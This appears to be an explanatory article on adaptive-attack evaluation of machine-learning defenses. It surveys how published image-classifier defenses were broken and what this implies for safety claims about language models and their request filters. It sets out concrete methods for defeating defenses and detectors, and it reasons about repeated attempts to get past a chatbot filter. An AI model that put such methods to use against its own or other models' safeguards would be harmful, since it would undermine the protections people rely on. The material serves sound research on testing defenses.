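# Adaptive-attack evaluation and what it teaches about judging AI safety claims

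## What an adaptive attack is and why safety claims need one

Adaptive-attack evaluation tests the defenses of machine-learning systems. Testers learn how a defense works, design attacks specifically against it, and count it as effective only against the attacks it withstands. The practice comes from computer security. Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, adopted it in the 2010s after attackers had broken many published defenses, and language models now have the same problem. Developers say that a chatbot will refuse to help with a weapon, or that a model no longer holds some piece of dangerous knowledge. These are safety claims, statements that a system will not do a certain harmful thing under stated conditions. Most safety claims rest on a defense, which is any change made to a model or system to stop an attack from succeeding, so the strength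 of the claim depends largely on how well that defense was tested.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The classifier, GoogLeNet, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

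The pattern looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated every point of it. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to lower a cost that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise that cost. For each pixel value, the gradient (the slope of the cost) shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would do the harm, and the attacker moves every value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

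η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss function and η the pattern to add. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

A change this small can matter because a picture contains so many numbers. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. The pattern changes each value by at most ε but shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. A tester who added random noise to the panda picture would probably have found little wrong.

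*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a general definition in which an adversarial example for a classifier f and a picture x with true label y is a second picture x′, close to x, for which f(x′) ≠ y. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t needs f(x′) = t. Researchers report a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still labels correctly under attack. With language models, the attacker more often wants text that the developer trained the model to withhold, and researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful goals that an attack achieves.

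### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

No defense holds against an attacker who may do anything. Someone who can rewrite the weights, or swap the panda for a photograph of an actual gibbon, can make any classifier answer "gibbon". Evaluators therefore fix a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal to the list and explain that, without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Critics have to respect the limits too. If a defense's designers claim robustness to changes of at most 1.5 by some measure of distance, an attacker who succeeds with a larger change has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defense.

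A user may learn very little from a claim that is true under its threat model. Carlini and colleagues concede that tiny pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend testing with them because, they argue, a model that fails such tests will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested twelve defenses for language models, distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. At the second level of access, that includes the model's scores for each possible label or next piece of text (the logits, or probabilities calculated from them). At the third, the attacker sees only the final answer,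 roughly like someone typing into a chatbot. White-box testing is more demanding. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes the "work factor", which compares the effort needed to get past a protection with the attacker's resources. Trying all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords is hard for someone typing guesses at a terminal, but takes about half a second for a computer that can try a million a second. The paper also notes that attackers can defeat many protections by finding a design mistake instead of trying every possibility, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long finding one will take. In machine learning, too, slowing an attack down does little to show that a defense is robust. If an attack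 takes one second on one classifier and ten seconds on another, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats the two as equally robust.

Computer security has a settled assumption that the attacker knows how the defense works. The principle goes back to August Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule is that the system must not require secrecy and that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The security must lie in the key alone. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

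Security engineers adopted it for practical reasons. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that if a mechanism does not depend on attackers' ignorance, many reviewers can examine it without endangering it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. They add that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design, because a defender who relied on the design's secrecy has to build a new system.

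Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a large language model meet the first condition rather poorly, because a developer whose weights leak cannot cheaply replace them.

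Hiding a design does slow real attackers down, and companies have good reason to do it. The principle allows this because it concerns what the evaluator assumes. A company can keep the workings of a filter private and still give them to its testers. It can also make a narrower claim, about attackers who lack the weights, if it says so. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires such claims to assume, at minimum, that attackers know the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

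### What a test can refute

A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks whose designers knew nothing about the defense and counts how many succeed. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defense, so an attack that was adaptive last year becomes static when someone reruns it unchanged against a new defense.

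Static results can make a defense look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers have tuned existing attacks on existing defenses, so there is a good chance that those attacks will work badly against a new defense whether or not it is sound. The standard example is gradient masking, in which a defense hides the slope that attacks follow but leaves the errors in place. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reports the same problem with every strategy its researchers had tested by then. Each might block one kind of attack but leave another way in for an attacker who knew about the defense.

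The logic can be put exactly. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, S the list that the evaluator ran, and s(a) the success rate of attack a. The safety claim concerns the largest value of s(a) anywhere in A. The evaluation yields, at best, the largest value in S. Since S is only a part of A,

max of s(a) over S ≤ max of s(a) over A

and the measured figure is a floor under the attacker's true success, however long the list.

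In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) take the worst loss that any permitted change to each picture in the data can cause a classifier, and define the adversarial risk L as the average of these losses. Evaluators usually can't compute L, so they run a particular attack and obtain a figure L̂, which is at most L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. A low L̂ may come from a robust model or from an obscure one, and evaluators can't tell which from L̂ alone. Similarly, an attack weaker than the best possible one gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which may give a false sense of security, according to *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019).

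When a researcher measures average error on held-out data, the estimate may be too high or too low, and more data brings it closer to the truth. But an adversarial test can only underestimate a model's worst-case error, and correcting that takes a better attack rather than more images.

A single successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim that no attack works, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use a "negative kind of requirement", because proving that a system meets it requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary can search for one deliberately.

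A single successful attack doesn't refute a claim about how often attacks succeed. If a developer claims that attacks succeed in at most 1% of attempts, the tester has to make enough attempts to estimate the rate.

Failed attacks are evidence that a defense works, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attack. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would have found adversarial inputs if the model did admit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new defenses have a serious flaw. If a static test exposes one flawed defense in ten, a defense that passes still has a 47% chance of being flawed. If an adaptive test exposes eight in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 17%. In practice, nobody knows what share of flawed defenses an adaptive test would expose. That share depends on the testers' skill and effort, and the testers are often the people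 who built the defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of some correctable mistake in applying them, and they ask designers to switch to attacking their own defense and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work.

A mathematical proof would avoid the problem because it covers every attack the threat model allows. Such proofs exist for some classifiers, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they generally apply only to a specific set of inputs, and that defenses with proofs tend to have far lower estimated robustness than the best defenses without them.

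### Three hundred attempts

A static score can miss what a persistent attacker can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer builds a filter to screen requests to a language model and tests it on 200 known attacks. The filter stops 199 of them, for an attack success rate of 0.5%, and the developer reports that it blocks 99.5% of attacks.

Now suppose that an attacker writes fresh attempts, and that each has an independent 1% chance of getting through. This is slightly worse than the developer's figure, as one would expect if the developer had the known attacks in mind when building the filter. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

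1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

and passes the halfway mark at the 69th attempt. If a single success is all the attacker needs, the filter has bought an afternoon or so. A filter ten times better, with a 0.1% chance per attempt, still gives way 26% of the time within 300 attempts, and 95% of the time within about 3,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which can fail in the defender's favour. A filter might block every attempt at 99 out of 100 harmful goals and no attempts at the last one. Averaged over goals, 1% of attempts would succeed, as before. But 300 attempts at a protected goal would all fail, while the first attempt at the unprotected goal would succeed. Attacks have the same average success rate against this filter as against one that lets through 1% of attempts at every goal, so a tester has to try the same goal many times to tell the two apart.

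The assumption that every attempt has the same 1% chance can also fail in the attacker's favour, which is the more usual worry, because attackers learn from each failure and change their next attempt. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance by a tenth of a percentage point (1% on the first, 1.1% on the second, and so on), the attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success by the 68th attempt rather than around the 300th. The standard gradient attack on a classifier also adapts at each step. The attacker changes the picture slightly, computes the slope again at the new point, and repeats, sometimes for a thousand steps. Hiding the slope makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Carlini and colleagues describe attacks on classifiers that use only the final label and often come close to the best white-box attacks, though they need many more queries.

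## How defenses for image classifiers failed, 2013 to 2018

Researchers began trying to defend image classifiers soon after they learned that very small changes to an image could fool one. By 2018 attackers had broken most of the defenses they had examined closely, usually by adapting an existing attack to the defense. One approach, adversarial training, survived the same scrutiny.

### The attack as an optimization problem

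A tiny change to a photograph does not change what it shows, so most people in the field assumed that a good classifier would give the same answer before and after. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption by searching for the smallest change r that makes a network f give a chosen wrong label l to a picture x:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

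Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and x + r must still be a valid picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the researchers minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l, trying different weights until the label flipped. For every picture they tried, on every network they studied, they found a nearly invisible change that worked. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

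"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared random noise with changes designed to cause errors, using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while designed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to 0%. Changes designed for one network often fooled others too. Depending on the pair of networks, the second got between 2% and 87% of the altered digits wrong, so an attacker could sometimes succeed without seeing the network under attack. Biggio and colleagues published attacks of the same kind in 2013.

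Most later work turns the problem round. The attacker fixes a limit ε on the size of the change and looks for the change d that does the most damage:

maximize L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss, y the correct label, and ‖d‖∞ the largest change to any single pixel value. The panda attack took one step of size ε along the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the picture. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

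xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

After each step of size α, the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the range, and may repeat the attack from several others.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the extra steps strengthen the attack. The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinarily trained network labelled 95.2% of untouched pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under the one-step attack, 4.1% under PGD with seven steps and 3.5% with twenty.

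### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defense called defensive distillation, which looked very strong at first. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns its raw scores z (the logits) into probabilities, and defensive distillation adds a constant T, the temperature, to that layer:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads a network's probabilities more evenly across the classes. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same high temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use. The designers hoped these softer labels would smooth away the blind spots that contained adversarial examples.

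In the designers' tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the one-step gradient attack, which they had not used in the original evaluation.

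The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, took a standard attack, scaled down the numbers going into the softmax and made two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the older attacks failed. They found that a network trained at T = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate for the division by T. The average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one. When the defender sets T back to 1, the logits stay that large because they are no longer divided by 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right class leads another by 5 points in an ordinary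 network. The other class then has a probability of somewhat under 1%, and the gradient is large enough for an attack to follow. If the lead is 500 points, that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both it and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then makes no change to the image. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that defensive distillation can be seen as an example of gradient masking.

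Carlini and Wagner's main attack avoids the problem because it works on the logits and not on the probabilities. For a target label t it solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original. In the second, Z(x′) is the vector of logits, and the difference measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest logit of any other label. Once the target leads by κ, the second term stops falling, and further optimization mainly shrinks the change to the picture. A search finds the constant c that balances the two terms.

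This attack and two variants for other measures of distance succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker had to change the pictures slightly more, with the average Euclidean distance rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the altered CIFAR-10 pictures still looked like the originals. Temperature had essentially no correlation with the distance the attacker needed (−0.05). When Carlini and Wagner reran one of the older attacks, its success fell as temperature rose, just as the designers had reported. The designers' measurements were correct, but they reflected the weakness of particular attacks.

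Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising κ so that the network was very confident in its wrong answers, and then tested the same images on the distilled network. With κ at 40, practically all of them worked. A κ of 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation had some effect, but not enough to stop an attacker. Dividing the logits by T should also have made the one-step attack work, but it did not, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

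### Ten ways to detect an attack

After several attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, some researchers tried the apparently easier task of detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They tested each against up to three attackers, following a scheme that Biggio and colleagues had used in 2013. One attacker did not know that a detector existed. Another knew everything, including the detector's weights. A third knew the method and how the defender had trained the detector, but had to train a substitute on separate data and hope that an attack on it would also work on the original.

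Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the pictures produced by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered pictures. The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

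Beating a detector requires an attack that fools two things at once, the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier G with one extra class meaning "adversarial". For the N ordinary classes, G has the original logits Z_F. For the extra class it has

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

where Z_D is the detector's score, positive when the detector judges the picture adversarial. Whenever Z_D is positive, the extra class has the highest score in G. An attacker who makes G give an ordinary wrong label has therefore evaded the detector too, and can search for such a picture with the usual method. Against a detector that had caught 98% of MNIST attacks made without knowledge of it, this approach succeeded every time. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 2.31.

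Another detector used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It ran each picture through the network 30 times and flagged the picture if the answers varied too much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the merged classifier, this detector still caught 60% of their pictures. They traced the attack's failure to the detector's measure of variation, which used probabilities. The scale of these probabilities changes enormously as a picture changes, so no single value of the constant c could balance the terms of the attack. They then dropped the merged classifier, drew K fixed copies of the network with different parts switched off, and minimized the sum of the attack losses over all K copies. A picture that fools all the copies will usually get the same wrong answer on every run. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

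The same attackers obtained both results, with full knowledge of the same detector. Had they stopped after the merged function, they would have reported that the detector withstood a white-box adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice of loss function often makes a defense look much stronger than it is. The dropout detector was still the best of the ten. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to change the images five times as much as without it, although the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction for further work.

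Some of the detectors relied on a difference between adversarial and natural pictures that was specific to one dataset. One used principal component analysis, which re-expresses a picture as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. On MNIST, adversarial examples used the least variable patterns much more than natural digits did. MNIST centres each digit in a larger frame, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and the attack happened to alter them. Adversarial examples that left the border unchanged would look normal. On CIFAR-10, which has no such frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. Another detector scored how typical a picture was, based on its activations in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals.

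### The 2018 conference defenses and three kinds of gradient masking

By then, attackers had broken enough individual defenses to suggest a common cause. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for it in papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, leaving out two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on attacks.

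Neither this study nor the study of detectors selected its targets for weakness, so the failure rates are evidence about the field at the time. All nine papers also argued that their methods would withstand adaptive white-box attacks. Some of the designers had tried such attacks on their own defenses and failed to break them.

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking caused by a defense's design, and they distinguish three forms of it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same three categories.

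Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight increase in the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere, and where a digit flips there is no slope at all. The attack that Athalye and colleagues developed, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, runs the defense as it is when computing the answer. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest case is a defense that cleans up a picture with some function g before classifying it. Since the cleaned picture g(x) looks much like x, the attacker can treat g as though it did nothing:

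∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current picture x̂, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and uses it to update x̂. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it points in a useful direction often enough. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in is a ramp that rises gradually where the real function jumps. The attacker must use the stand-in only for the gradient, because using it in the forward pass as well made the attack completely ineffective against one of the defenses.

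Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they run. One defense resized each picture to a random size and padded it with a random amount of blank border. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation, is to follow the average gradient over the random choices t:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

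The attacker draws k random transformations, computes a gradient for each and takes the mean. Against a defense that randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% for image changes of the size its designers had considered. The resizing defense's designers had tested an attack over a small fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed one over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on ten runs out of ten.

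Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies. The gradient through the loop is roughly the product of the slopes of its steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Neither gradient is useful to an attacker. Two of the defenses, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, had loops of this kind. Both used a model of natural images to replace each input with a similar, more natural one.

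An attacker can avoid the loop with a change of variables. They write the picture as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). They can then search over z and differentiate f(h(z)), which contains no loop. Defense-GAN has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. The attacker looks for a z that makes G(z) close to the original digit but wrongly classified:

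minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is the attack loss. Athalye and colleagues found such pictures every time, at about 1.5 times the distance that an undefended classifier required. This showed that the principle behind Defense-GAN was unsound, because a perfect version of the loop would leave these pictures as they were. The real loop is imperfect and shifts them slightly, which spoiled the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to fall back on the smooth stand-in and succeeded only 45% of the time. This is the defense they count as partly broken, and it owed its partial survival to an accident of its implementation.

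The table compares accuracy under the designers' own attacks with accuracy under the new ones, for the defenses where both figures are available.

| Defense | Pictures | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image cleaning and compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
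| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% or more | 55% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The second row shows that adding a defense, in this case thermometer encoding, can make a classifier weaker. Athalye and colleagues measured about 50% accuracy for adversarial training alone, under changes of the same size. They suggest that the designers trained the combined model against a comparatively weak attack of their own, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

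### Warning signs in a results table

Signs of gradient masking often appear in a paper's reported results. Athalye and colleagues list five. Each involves comparing two attacks, one of which should logically do better, so a reader can often check for these signs without running code.

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. An attacker who may take many steps has all the options of an attacker who may take one. If the iterative attack does worse, it has probably become stuck.
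- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. Someone with the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so full access can't be a handicap. The designers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but pictures made on a different network and carried over brought it down to 67%.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails to reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the picture entirely. The designers of Defense-GAN ran an unlimited attack that fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
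- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If blind search does better than following the slope, the slope is misleading.
- A larger limit does not bring more success. Every change that a small limit permits, a larger one permits too, and a much larger limit should make the attacker's task much easier.

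Mądry and colleagues used similar reasoning to question an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey image, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

If any of these signs appears, the attack is failing because of its own flaws and the reported accuracy is too high. An attack can still be weak without showing any of them, and Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case of masking. The evaluation guides of 2019 and 2020 included many of the same checks.

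### Why adversarial training held

Two of the nine ICLR papers survived, and both relied on adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data in 2013, and found that a small network made fewer mistakes on ordinary digits as a result. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a single optimization problem:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

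In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights θ that keep the average of those losses low. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly, and repeats with the next batch. Because the attack changes with the network, the network can't simply learn to resist a fixed set of altered pictures.

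The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network against the one-step attack, it labelled 95.1% of pictures correctly under that attack, more than the 90.3% it managed on untouched pictures. Under PGD its accuracy was 0.0%. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of changes, and the network had learned to recognize those. A paper that tested only with the one-step attack would have reported that the network was robust.

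Training against PGD gave a much less impressive figure, but one that has proved more reliable. The large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, about eight points fewer than an ordinary network, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. On MNIST, with much larger changes allowed, the corresponding network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defense, they measured 47% accuracy and could not disprove the claim.

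This claim held when others fell for several reasons. The method does not hide the gradient. Gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network work as they should and fool it on more than half of CIFAR-10 pictures, and Mądry and colleagues had run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues list. They also had evidence that PGD comes close to solving the inner problem. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different places but reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. If much worse changes were common, some of those searches should have found one. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD. They also found that the network has to be large enough, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every picture to the same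 class.

The evidence is not a proof, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that gradient searches could miss isolated changes to an image that do much more damage. They published their code and invited others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which let people with no stake in the defense look for such changes.

The other surviving paper described a variant of adversarial training and claimed much less. It reported 16% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, with changes about half the size that Mądry and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. The defense was weak, since Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70% accuracy at that smaller size. But the claim was accurate. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the 16% either, and they attributed this to the strong attack used in the paper's own evaluation.

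The claim for adversarial training also holds only within its threat model. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell sharply once an attacker could make changes slightly larger than those used in training. Athalye and colleagues add that training only on changes capped per pixel gives limited protection against attacks with a different kind of cap, and that others had found the method difficult to scale to ImageNet.

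## Rules for evaluation and the papers that missed them, 2019 to 2024

By the end of 2018, attackers had seen designers of defenses make the same mistakes often enough to list them. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues published the list as a checklist for people who design or review defenses. Its nine contributors included both attackers and designers, among them Papernot, whose defensive distillation had failed in 2016, and Mądry, whose adversarial training had withstood attacks.

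### The 2019 checklist

The most important rules start with defining a precise threat model and assuming the attacker knows the defense. Designers should then attack the whole defense, from input to answer, with a loss function adapted to it. They should also publish their code and trained models so that others can test the defense without rebuilding it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 conference defenses as evaluating them.

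Several other items on the list are controls that test the attack. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. Most white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 finish within 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million. If a defense makes random choices, the tester should fix those choices and check that the attack now works. If it still fails, the attack probably has a bug. Anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on a defense that others have already broken. The list also includes the warning signs of gradient masking.

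Carlini and colleagues also explain how to combine the results of several attacks. The right figure takes the worst result for each picture and then averages:

robust accuracy = mean over pictures x of ( min over attacks a of correct(a, x) )

Here correct(a, x) is 1 if the classifier still gives the right label after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of pictures. A designer who reports each attack separately will report 60% robust accuracy. If the attacks fool the classifier on entirely different pictures, its true robust accuracy is at most 20%.

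Carlini and colleagues warned against relying on their checklist. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a worthless defense could satisfy all of them, while Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, did not. They expected the common mistakes to change over time. They also thought outsiders would still need to retest defenses whose designers had followed every item, and estimated that only one paper retested defenses for every ten that proposed one.

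### Thirteen more defenses

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues checked whether the advice had worked. They estimated that the share of new defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially weakened every one.

Tramèr and colleagues say in their abstract that all thirteen defenses they studied had attempted adaptive evaluation, but their case studies describe three of the papers as containing no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. So the study shows at most ten failed adaptive evaluations, which is still a lot. They picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field. They did report every defense they had picked, and the designers of twelve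 confirmed the results.

Breaking the thirteen defenses required no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without working out what needed to change. K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen, illustrates how to adapt an attack to a specific defense.

A neural network passes a picture through layers of units, and each unit outputs a number. Xiao and colleagues, who designed this defense, let only the k largest outputs of each layer through:

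φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three units output 0.90, 0.80 and 0.79 (invented numbers) and k is 2. The layer keeps the two largest outputs and passes on 0.90, 0.80 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture turns the last two outputs into 0.79 and 0.80, the layer passes on 0.90, 0 and 0.80 instead. Over many layers, these switches make the network's output change abruptly, so the gradient at any point is informative only very close to that point. Xiao and colleagues designed the layer this way to defeat attacks that follow gradients. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with the new layers and 50.0% when they added adversarial training.

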